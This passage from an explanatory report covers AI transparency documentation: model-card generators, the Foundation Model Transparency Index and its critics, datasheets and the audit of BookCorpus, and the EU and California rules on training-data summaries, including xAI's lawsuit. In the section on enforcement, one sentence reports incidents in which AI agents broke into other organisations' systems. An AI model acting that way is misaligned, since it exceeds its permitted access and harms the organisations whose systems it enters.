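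More recent work has focused on getting cards written at all. Zhang and colleagues put the number of models and datasets on sites like Hugging Face at more than two million. At 40 minutes each, even a million cards would take about 350 years of full-time work. Toma and colleagues built two tools that write cards using a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. One rearranges an existing card under the standard headings. In tests on the 48 long cards, it lost a median of 4.5% of the items of information, and people had to correct invented or misread content in about 10% of the sections.

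The second tool, MCGenie, writes a new card from the files that developers store with a model, such as research papers and configuration files. Of the 48 cards it wrote, 26 had no wrong sections, and the other 22 had between one and three wrong sections out of 34. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, often over a number, and about 23% were claims with no support in the files. Sometimes the developer's files were inconsistent. The paper for Whisper, a speech recognition model, describes an input with 80 channels, while the configuration file for the version in question specifies 128.

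These results probably make the tool look better than it would be in ordinary use. Other language models judged whether each section was correct, but only against the files that the generated card cited, because some complete sets of files were too long. If MCGenie missed a damaging test result in another file, this check wouldn't have caught it. The 48 models were also popular and well documented. Removing the research paper harmed the generated cards more than removing any other kind of file, and a model whose developer never wrote a card may well have no paper either.

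Zhang and colleagues created a larger test for such tools, with 2,541 models and datasets. Each tool writes a card from the research paper alone, and the researchers compare that card with a reference card that also draws on the code and the Hugging Face page. They found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source. The reference cards are imperfect, since language models drafted and edited them. Two experts rated a sample of the edited cards, and the average ratings ranged from 3.7 to 4.5 out of 5, depending on the expert and the editing model. *AdaQE-CG* (2026), which presents another card generator, also relies on language models as judges.

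Generating model cards automatically could help a lot with the sections on training, licences and how to run a model, where the facts already exist and only need collecting. But it can't supply results for tests that nobody ran. MCGenie left the intersectional results blank in 41 of its 48 cards, only slightly fewer than the 44 blanks in the originals.

### System cards and a score out of 100

A system card covers a deployed AI system, such as a chatbot with its filters and other safeguards, and describes the safety tests the developer ran. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and other large developers now publish similar documents under various names. These documents have no fixed list of sections, so two developers can publish long reports that give readers very little to compare.

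The Foundation Model Transparency Index makes such comparisons possible. A foundation model is roughly what the AI Act calls a general-purpose AI model. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with one point for each item it discloses in enough detail. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 cover the model and its release, including tests of its abilities and risks, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as usage and the handling of incidents. One indicator, for example, is whether the developer discloses how much energy it used to build the model.

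For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus, then sent each company its provisional score. The companies could correct mistakes or publish new information, and this stage raised scores by almost ten points on average.

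| Edition | Companies | Who prepared the reports | Indicators | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The Index team, from public information | The original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | The same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the Index team for six others | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged | 40.69 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in any edition. Writer and AI21 Labs followed with 72 and 66, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The top three all sell mainly to other businesses, whose lawyers and engineers can ask for information before signing a contract. This commercial pressure probably helps, although Amazon sells its models the same way and scored 39.

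According to the detailed results, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. Only IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. Such overlap can inflate scores because the model has already seen the questions. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

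A score can also leave out useful disclosures that match none of the indicators. Wan and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card addendum on sensitive conversations, which earned no points even though it made OpenAI considerably more open than Anthropic about effects on users' mental health.

### Why the average rose and fell

Much of the drop from 58 to about 41 comes from changes in the Index rather than from companies becoming less transparent. Only nine indicators stayed the same in 2025, and the team made many of the others stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, however general, but now it has to list the capabilities that it specifically trained the model to improve.

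Four companies were also new to the Index in 2025. Alibaba scored 26, DeepSeek 32, and Midjourney and xAI 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its staff were too busy. When the Index team scored a company without a report, it searched public sources but couldn't include anything that only an insider would know.

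Some of the fall came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024, but not in 2025. Fewer companies described the stages of training than in earlier editions. Meta's total score halved and Mistral's fell by more than two-thirds, though the stricter indicators make it hard to say how much either company changed its behaviour.

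The rise in 2024 needs the same caution. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, reused the original indicators after only six months, but this time the companies prepared the reports and could include previously unpublished information. On average, they disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. Some of it was modest, such as confirming that they had used no human labour to create training data. Still, this is better evidence of an effect than the download experiment provides, because the companies disclosed the information after being asked for it specifically.

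### Points for paperwork

The main objection to the Index is that it rewards companies for publishing documents, whether or not the documents are accurate or useful. Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) made this case in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, published on the blog of the open research group EleutherAI in the month the first edition appeared. They called the Index "a mostly pay-to-win game" in which a company can hire staff to write something about every item.

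The critics' best example was GPT-4, which scored 48 out of 100 even though OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model. GPT-4 received half the available points for methods and basic model information. By their count, only three of the 100 points were for releasing the training data and the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which outsiders can use to check a developer's claims.

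The critics had a stake in the argument because they had worked on BLOOM-Z, an openly released research model, or belonged to institutions that had. They believed the Index had scored it unfairly. They pointed out that BLOOM-Z lost a point for not reporting who owned the computers used in training, although the model's paper included this. Several other indicators, such as how a company enforces its terms of service, made little sense for a model that anyone can download and run. These complaints seem fair, and they suggest that the Index is better suited to comparing commercial services than research projects.

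In correspondence that EleutherAI quotes, the Index team defended its treatment of open models by saying that a developer who releases weights can earn points on six indicators, including change log and versioning policy. The critics replied that GPT-4 had earned five of the six without releasing its weights. On the broader charge, the Index's first edition had already acknowledged that companies can turn transparency into a game.

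The 2025 edition answers part of the objection. Wan and colleagues say that earlier editions gave points for disclosures that weren't useful, such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation". They now also require companies to publish code and prompts before they count a test as repeatable by outsiders. Under the new rules, OpenAI's o3 earned no points for basic model information, where GPT-4 had earned half. But the scoring still doesn't include a check on whether a company's figures are true. IBM earned a point for estimating that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, and it would presumably have earned the same point for a wrong estimate of $5 million. The Index measures how much a company has disclosed, so a high score isn't evidence that the company's tests are good.

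### Legal duties to publish

Participation in the Index is voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions legally require system cards. Wan and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires little public disclosure specifically from developers of general-purpose models, apart from the summary of training data. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will comply, only encourages them to consider publishing more. Its signatories scored about 11 points higher than other companies on the Index in 2025, but the Code came out midway through the scoring, so it's unlikely to have caused the difference.

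California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, goes further on safety documents. It applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators.

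The law deals with two weaknesses of voluntary cards. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Otherwise readers would have to compare versions themselves. Undisclosed changes to these frameworks are enough of a concern that *Silent Revision* (2026) is devoted to measuring them.

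Proving a statement false will still be difficult without access to the company's records, and developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. SB 53 also leaves out much of what Mitchell and colleagues wanted. The report must include the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, but a developer can comply without publishing error rates for older people or people with darker skin.

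## Datasheets for training datasets

The invented card for the bank's face-matching model described the training data in one line, as licensed photos of which 9% showed people aged 60 or over. That might explain why the model rejected so many older customers. But a buyer still wouldn't know who took the photos, whether the people in them consented, or whether the supplier had discarded any. A datasheet is a separate document that covers these matters for a single dataset. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) and published the paper's final version in 2021.

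### Questions instead of boxes

The idea comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with every component, however simple, listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers need this information because a small imperfection in a capacitor may be harmless in one circuit and serious in another. The comparison is limited because dataset creators have no equivalent of the international standards for testing components. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains.

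The questions fall into seven groups that follow the life of a dataset. The table gives one question from each group, with answers for BookCorpus, a collection of ebooks that companies used to train early language models. The answers come from *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021).

| Group | One of its questions | Answer for BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|
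| Motivation | Why did the creators make the dataset? | To train a model that matched film dialogue with passages in books |
| Composition | Does it contain errors or repeated items? | Yes; 2,930 books appear more than once |
| Collection process | Did the people concerned consent? | No |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did the creators keep the raw data? | Unknown |
| Uses | Which tasks does it not suit? | Not settled; be cautious with any task |
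| Distribution | Does a licence or copyright restrict it? | The dataset has no stated restrictions, but many of the books do |
| Maintenance | Is there a list of corrections? | No |

Gebru and colleagues wrote datasheets as questions because they wanted dataset creators to think while answering, and they opposed automating the answers for the same reason. They recommended reading all the questions before collecting any data, when a team that can't say how it will get consent still has time to change its plan.

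Gebru and colleagues also tried the questions on product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were in a separate section, so the researchers moved each question to the stage it concerned. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced compliance questions with factual ones. Engineers have to reproduce the notice that people received, for example, rather than judge whether the collection was lawful.

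Shorter formats soon followed. Google released a data card, a lightweight datasheet, with its Open Images dataset, and Pushkarna and colleagues later developed data cards into a framework covering a dataset's whole life cycle. A dataset nutrition label is mostly numerical, showing how often each value occurs and which values occur together. For the bank's photos, a label could show how many of the older people had darker skin, while a datasheet should also explain why there were so few. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) used both datasheets and nutrition labels for three popular datasets, but gave the rest short "data briefs" because the two formats took too much work to repeat.

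### Reconstructing BookCorpus

Researchers from the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected BookCorpus from Smashwords, a site for self-published ebooks. The dataset helped train Google's BERT, OpenAI's early GPT models, and more than thirty others. Its creators had described it in only a short paragraph and six statistics, such as the number of books and words. Years later, Bandy and Vincent, who had not been involved in creating it, set out to answer every datasheet question about it.

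By then the creators had stopped distributing the dataset and were telling visitors to collect their own copy. Bandy and Vincent got the files from the creators' website anyway, through a security flaw that they then reported. To check that they had the right files, they counted the words in two large files of sentences. The total, 984,846,357, exactly matched the count in the original paper. A folder of individual books held the reported 11,038 books, plus two files that combined whole genres, but the books contained over 170 million fewer words than the sentence files. Bandy and Vincent could explain only part of the difference.

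They found repeated books by looking for identical file names, then compared the files' contents with a standard program and inspected the five cases where copies differed. Of the 7,185 different books, 4,255 appeared once, 2,101 twice, 741 three times, 82 four times and six five times. More than a third of the files were therefore repeats. The creators had sorted the books into folders by genre, and a book listed under both romance and young adult fiction seems to have been put in both folders.

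Another 98 files were empty. The creators had reported including only books longer than 20,000 words, but 655 files were shorter than that, including 291 under 10,000 words, so many had probably lost part of their text.

Bandy and Vincent counted sentences about copyright in BookCorpus. One telling readers who hadn't bought the book to return to Smashwords and buy it appeared 788 times. Another, forbidding redistribution, appeared 111 times, and a similar one for free books appeared 109 times. They concluded that distributing BookCorpus violated the restrictions on many of the books, though they left the legal details to copyright experts. The counts don't show how many authors had objected in advance, because a book with three copies in the dataset could be counted three times and a notice worded differently wouldn't be counted at all.

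The datasheet has mistakes of its own. It gives the number of books that were no longer free as 406 in one answer and 438 in another. Its estimate of 3,490 authors is based on 7,815 books, a transposition of 7,185; the correct figure would give about 3,200 authors. These errors don't affect the main findings, but they show why a second person should check even a careful datasheet.

### Whether engineers notice more

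Bandy and Vincent showed that a datasheet can reveal serious problems, but engineers who receive one may not act differently. *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) describes an experiment that tested whether they do, which was also published as an article in 2021. Boyd asked 23 machine learning engineers to think aloud while spending about 25 minutes planning a face recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops, which wanted to spot repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour. All of them received 171 photos, of which about 71% showed men and 89% white people. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet.

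Seven of the 11 participants given a datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet. Ten of the 11 opened the datasheet, and four of the seven raised their first concern while reading it. One participant had been joking about how much of it to ignore, but became uneasy after reading that nobody had analysed the effect on the people in the photos.

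The result is encouraging but weak. If datasheets made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Boyd also wrote the datasheet, which stated plainly that the website the photos came from had mostly white and male users. Every engineer without a datasheet named at least one problem in the interview afterwards, though five did so only when Boyd asked directly about ethical or legal issues. A manager might get much of the same benefit with less work by asking a team that question.

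### Short answers and empty fields

Datasheets written at work are rarely as good as Boyd's. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 14 practitioners at one large technology company, held before and after they received a 15-page form with 51 datasheet questions. Of the 11 completed forms the team analysed, only one had consistently detailed answers. Its author spent five or six hours on it, though much of that went on noting where the company already kept the information. The others took between half an hour and three hours.

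Gebru and colleagues had worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, but many still begin with "Is there" or "Does the dataset", followed by a request for details. The practitioners tended to answer only the first part. Five gave some form of "no" when asked whether there were tasks the dataset shouldn't be used for. They usually left a question blank when they didn't know the answer, and only one asked a colleague for help. "My job is to ship stuff," one said. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

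Heger and colleagues gave everyone the full list, although its designers advise adapting it, so a shorter form might have worked better. The practitioners also saw uses for datasheets, such as finding suitable data and keeping knowledge when a colleague leaves. But they thought mostly about their own team's needs, and gave less thought to whether they should use a dataset than to whether company policy allowed it.

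*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) analysed all 7,433 dataset cards then on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, or popular datasets may have more conscientious owners.

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) covers far more of the site, with 554,300 datasets, but checks only short labels. Every dataset had a creation date, which the site records automatically. Only 12.9% had a label for their intended task, and 10.2% had one for language.

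The newest count, *CroissantMiner* (2026), found more complete documentation because it covers datasets with a research paper. It checked 602 papers for the information in 30 fields from Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. On average, the papers contained the information for 19.2 fields, or 64%. More than 90% described the dataset's uses and limitations, but fewer than a quarter gave the collection period or explained what data was missing.

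### Three choices for the writer

It seems best for a dataset's creators to record its history as they collect the data, and for somebody else to check the contents before release. Bandy and Vincent wrote a datasheet for BookCorpus years after it was created. They could still count duplicates, but had to answer "unknown" when asked who had collected the books, when, and whether anyone had kept the raw files. Creators can record these facts during collection, but they may not see their own mistakes, and they can't know every future use. The creators of BookCorpus had published a count of 11,038 books without mentioning the duplicates.

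The writer must also choose between free text and machine-readable fields. Free text has room for an awkward explanation, but its quality varies. In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) looked for good examples and still found repetition and uneven detail in their ten datasheets and ten model cards. A buyer also can't easily search a thousand free-text documents for datasets whose subjects gave consent. A couple of the practitioners in Heger's study suggested drop-down menus, which would shorten the form and make the answers easier to combine. A yes-or-no menu, though, would lose the wording of the consent, which might cover medical research but not advertising.

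*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined machine-readable inventories of the parts of AI models on Hugging Face. The description field was often filled in, but seldom with a meaningful description, and many inventories didn't declare the datasets.

Automatic tools could make this worse. When a paper lacks some information, the card generator in *AdaQE-CG* fills the gap with material from the cards of similar datasets. Language models rated its data cards above human-written ones. Borrowing may produce a reasonable guess for a field such as the file format, but for consent it could produce a convincing account of consent that was never given. Leaving that field blank would be much safer.

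*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that companies refuse to register any training dataset without a datasheet. This would address missing datasheets, but probably not datasheets filled in with one-word answers, unless someone had the authority to send those back.

The last choice is whether to write one sheet for a dataset or a new one for each version. BookCorpus has a 2020 replacement, BookCorpusOpen, with 17,868 books. Romance fell from 26% of the original to 18% of the new version, and the 600 files in the original's vampire folder have no counterpart in the new one. A single sheet would mislead readers who use the version it doesn't describe. Even Bandy and Vincent couldn't be sure that their files were the version Google had used for BERT.

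Gebru and colleagues recommend a new sheet with each update, which is manageable for a dataset that changes once a year. A team whose dataset changes hourly would either spend all its time writing sheets or let them go out of date. A practical compromise is to write the purpose, sources and consent arrangements by hand and have software recount the contents for each version, labelling every count with the date and version number.

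### Data on the scale of the web

Gebru and colleagues designed the datasheet questions mainly for datasets that don't change and have an identifiable creator. Heger and colleagues tried to recruit people who worked with such datasets, but ten of the 14 participants chose one that grew continuously. When asked over what period the team had collected the data, one participant replied that collection had started when the company was founded. Others had combined several datasets and didn't know which one to describe.

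The collections behind large language models have both problems, and nobody can read more than a tiny part of them. Software can count duplicates, empty files and languages, but it is less helpful for judging what the text means. In BookCorpus, which is small by current standards, Bandy and Vincent found 537,878 different sentences that contained a word from a standard list of obscenities. Some were slurs or pornography, others were mild swearing in dialogue, and they would have had to read the sentences to tell which were which.

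Reading a random sample helps estimate how common a feature is, provided the feature isn't rare. A thousand documents are enough to estimate the share with a copyright notice to within about three percentage points, however large the dataset is. But a sample of that size would almost certainly include no examples of something that occurs in one document in 100,000, even though a billion-document dataset would contain 10,000 such documents.

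When a dataset combines named sources, as the Pile does with BookCorpusOpen and others, a developer could write a datasheet for each source and another on how the sources were filtered and combined. This works less well for a general web crawl, where the sources are millions of sites with different owners.

The questions about people are the hardest to answer at this scale. A developer that scraped the web usually can't find out the age or ethnicity of the people who wrote the text, or ask for their consent. It could answer "no" to the consent question for the entire dataset, but a novelist couldn't learn from that answer whether her book was included. She couldn't learn it from the training-data summaries that the EU and California require either.

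## Public summaries of training data in the EU and California

Datasheets are voluntary, but two laws now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Article 53 of the AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even under a free open-source licence, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content using an official form. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" but provides no form. If vague wording is the main reason transparency rules produce so little useful information, the European summaries should be much better than the Californian ones.

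### The European form, field by field

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and 34 paragraphs of guidance. The summary's main purpose is to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. It should be "generally comprehensive" without being technically detailed, so most fields leave the provider something to keep to itself:

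| Part of the form | What the provider must state | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Size and type | Whether it used text, images, audio or video; one of three size ranges for each; kinds of content; languages; latest collection date | Exact sizes; the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset, one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type | Names of smaller datasets |
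| Licensed data | Whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders, and for which types of data | The licensors, the works and the amount |
| Other private data | Names of the main datasets that are already public knowledge; a general description of the rest | Names that aren't public knowledge |
| Crawled websites | Names, purposes and behaviour of its crawlers (programs that collect web pages); dates; kinds of site; the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains; individual pages and works |
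| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with its AI or on data from its other services, and which services | The amount |
| Synthetic data | The AI models that generated it | The amount |
| Rights and illegal content | How it respects opt-outs from text and data mining; how it removes illegal content | Details of its internal practices |

The size ranges are wide. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so two providers could tick the same box even if one used 10,000 times as much text as the other.

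The 3% threshold can also leave large datasets unnamed. A provider that used 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets would have to name only those with more than 300 billion tokens. BookCorpus, the collection of ebooks that Bandy and Vincent documented, has roughly 1.3 billion tokens, so the provider would have to name it only if it were over 200 times larger.

An illustrator who sells prints from her own website might want to know whether an image model was trained on one of her drawings. The list of crawled domains is the field most likely to help her, but it only has to cover the top 10% of domains, which is unlikely to include a small personal site. Small and medium-sized providers can list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If she also posts her work on a large art platform, she might find the platform on the list, but she still wouldn't know whether the crawler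 had collected her drawing.

The list also leaves out pages that somebody else crawled. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a provider that downloads it has to name the archive but none of the websites in it. The Commission recommends but does not require that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they used content from a domain that isn't on the list.

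Earlier proposals would have made slightly more information public. In a January 2025 draft, the AI Office (2025), the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, proposed disclosing the total size of licensed data, the names of large private datasets and a separate list of top domains for each type of data. The campaign group Open Future (2024) had proposed weighted lists, which would also show how much content came from each site.

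### How researchers grade the summaries

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) break the form into 242 questions. For example, they ask separately whether a provider has given its name and whether it has given contact details. A summary gets 1, 0.5 or 0 for each applicable question, multiplied by a weight for the question's importance.

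They combine the results into two scores, each a percentage with a letter grade. Transparency covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. Usefulness covers accessibility (how easily readers can find and use the document) and comprehension (whether the intended readers can understand it).

One researcher scored each summary and a second checked the scores, which is weaker than having both score every summary independently. The researchers chose the weights themselves and had not yet tested the method with artists, publishers or regulators. They also gave marks for optional information, so a provider could comply fully with the law and still lose points. As outsiders, they couldn't compare a summary with the data behind it, so a high score for correctness doesn't prove that a summary is true.

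Their first five assessments included the best and worst summaries they had found. The Swiss Apertus models scored highest, and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest. The table shows their transparency scores:

| Part of the summary | Apertus | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The document itself (structure, version, labelling) | 87% | 87% |
| General information | 75% | 71% |
| Public datasets | 100% | 4% |
| Private datasets | 100% | 54% |
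| Crawled websites | 100% | 0% |
| User data | 100% | 0% |
| Synthetic and other data | 100% | 9% |
| Rights and illegal content | 100% | 52% |
| Overall | 93% (A) | 33% (D) |

The two documents identify the model and its developer about equally well. They differ in how much they disclose about where the data came from, which is what the illustrator wants to know. The Apertus team filled in every field and marked those that didn't apply. Microsoft left out the section on user data. In the field for whether the developer used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

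Apertus scored 97% (A+) for usefulness, and Phi-4 scored 25% (F). The comparison is somewhat unfair to Microsoft, which titled its document "Data Summary" and never presented it as the summary the AI Act requires. Microsoft also released Phi-4 before August 2025, and the Act gives providers of such models until August 2027 to publish a summary.

Some high scores also come from having little to report. Apertus has no usefulness score for crawled websites, user data or synthetic data, apparently because so few of those questions applied. The image company Bria AI trained its model only on licensed data, for which the form requires little more than ticking boxes. Its summary got an A for usefulness, although the form didn't require it to name any licensors.

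### From five summaries to 80

The duty to publish summaries began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it for another year. By late January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found only the Phi-4 document and four summaries, which came from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, Bria AI and SpeakLeash, a Polish open-source project.

The largest developers had published almost nothing about their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduces what OpenAI, Google and Mistral wrote about the data used to train GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3. Each passage is at most a paragraph long, and OpenAI's is a single sentence. All three companies had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. When the news outlet Euractiv asked about the missing summaries, Google and OpenAI said they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral didn't respond.

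Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, suggested that companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement. Later counts of published summaries support this. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, counted 39 summaries by 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began. By December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80. Part of the increase comes from new models and more time spent searching. But OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had each gone from no summaries to several, most likely because they could now be fined.

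The number of summaries grew much more than their quality improved. Of the 64 summaries that the lab had graded by December, 46 got a C or C+ for transparency. No summary from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI scored above C+ for transparency. Twenty-seven summaries got a D+ or lower for usefulness, including every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. One summary from Pleias, a small French developer, got an A+ for both.

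The lab's August review explains these grades:

- No provider had said which websites it crawled, although the form requires the top domains.
- Most had named Common Crawl but not the version they used. The archive publishes dated versions, so readers couldn't work out which pages a model had trained on.
- Some, including Mistral, had not named their crawlers. A website owner who doesn't know a crawler's name can't easily block it.
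- Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a given date, and Microsoft that it "may use" a method of filtering out illegal content. Neither phrase tells the reader what the company did for that particular model.
- Google covered whole families of models with one document, despite differences in how it had trained them.
- xAI's section on illegal content did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

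The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. Blankvoort and colleagues want the AI Office to publish every summary on one central website, replace some of the free text with structured fields, and test the form with people who would use it.

Most of these faults occur because providers don't follow the form. If they completed the mandatory fields, the illustrator would get more information without any change to the law.

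The lab also believes that 46 models lack a required summary. This count is preliminary because related models can sometimes share a summary. For example, OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab isn't sure whether Sol needs its own. The list also includes four of IBM's Granite models and two of Writer's Palmyra models. IBM and Writer came first and second in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, so if the list is right, a company can rank near the top of a voluntary index without meeting a legal requirement.

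### Enforcement since August

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to order corrections and impose fines up to the same maximum as for breaches of Article 50. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Any person or organisation can also use a complaints tool, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

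Training data may not be the Office's first priority. In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links these requests to incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, reports that the Office is also investigating the training summaries. By early December there were no reports of a fine over a summary.

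The AI Office can check that a provider has filled in the form correctly, but the Commission's guidance rules out checking whether the provider used particular works.

### California's twelve topics

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released to Californians since January 2022, including free ones. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists the 12 topics developers must cover. They must give the sources or owners of their datasets, the datasets' purpose, the number and types of data points, and whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent. They must state whether they bought or licensed the datasets, whether these contain personal information or aggregate consumer information, and how and why they cleaned or modified the data. They must also disclose the collection period, the date of first use and any use of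 synthetic data.

Some of California's requirements are more direct than the European form, which has no yes-or-no question about copyright. But California doesn't define how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. OpenAI answered that its datasets include "data that may be protected by copyright" as well as public-domain data, which is true of almost any model trained on the web. Anthropic explained more, including that it collects public web pages with a general-purpose crawler, but neither company named a dataset.

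An illustrator might still learn roughly when data collection began. OpenAI's disclosure puts the start at around 2018, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), but that date doesn't help her much if the collection never stopped.

Nobody has graded the California and EU summaries on the same scale, but most of the EU summaries name Common Crawl, while OpenAI and Anthropic named no datasets in their California summaries. The EU form has a separate field for public datasets, which seems to have produced slightly more specific answers.

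AB 2013 also names no agency to enforce it. California's attorney general would probably enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, and Shen and colleagues put the penalty at up to $2,500 per violation. The California justice department has requested money to monitor and enforce the duty. An artist could sue under the same law, but she would have to show that she lost money because of the missing disclosure. A loss caused by the training itself might not count. She could win an order requiring disclosure or get her money back, but she couldn't collect the civil penalty.

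### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok and now part of SpaceX, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the law took effect. It described training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In January, xAI (2026) asked the court to stop the state from enforcing the law while the case continued. It argued that the law takes property without compensation by forcing it to reveal trade secrets, that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and that it is too vague to follow.

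Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in early March. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. Bernal treated the summaries as likely commercial speech, which governments can regulate more freely than other speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. He did not make a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional.

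xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argued that California had defended the law only by citing "consumer curiosity", which even Bernal had thought insufficient, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replied that the summaries help people compare systems and judge where their biases might come from. A group of AI researchers supported the state. As MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports, they argued that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and overlap with test questions.

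The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and the law remained in force.

Forrest's question would be easier to answer if California had an official form with a fixed list of fields, because companies could see how much the state requires. The law instead requires a "high-level summary" on 12 open-ended topics, which could be two pages or 200. The vague wording makes the law easier to comply with but also easier to attack.

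The ruling could affect other transparency laws. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) points out that xAI wants to narrow a Supreme Court doctrine that lets governments require businesses to disclose plain facts. If the Ninth Circuit agreed, companies could make the same argument against California's safety law, SB 53, and against disclosure rules outside AI.

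### What competitors could learn

The trade-secret argument has some force. Choosing, cleaning and mixing training data takes expensive experiments, and Goodwin compares the result to a secret recipe. A competitor that learned which unusual datasets a company had bought, and in what proportions it mixed them, could skip much of that work. In its reply brief, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell competitors what to collect. California's law also applies to models released since the start of 2022, more than two years before the state passed it. Sokhansanj thinks this could help xAI, because courts consider whether a company reasonably expected confidentiality when it developed the information.

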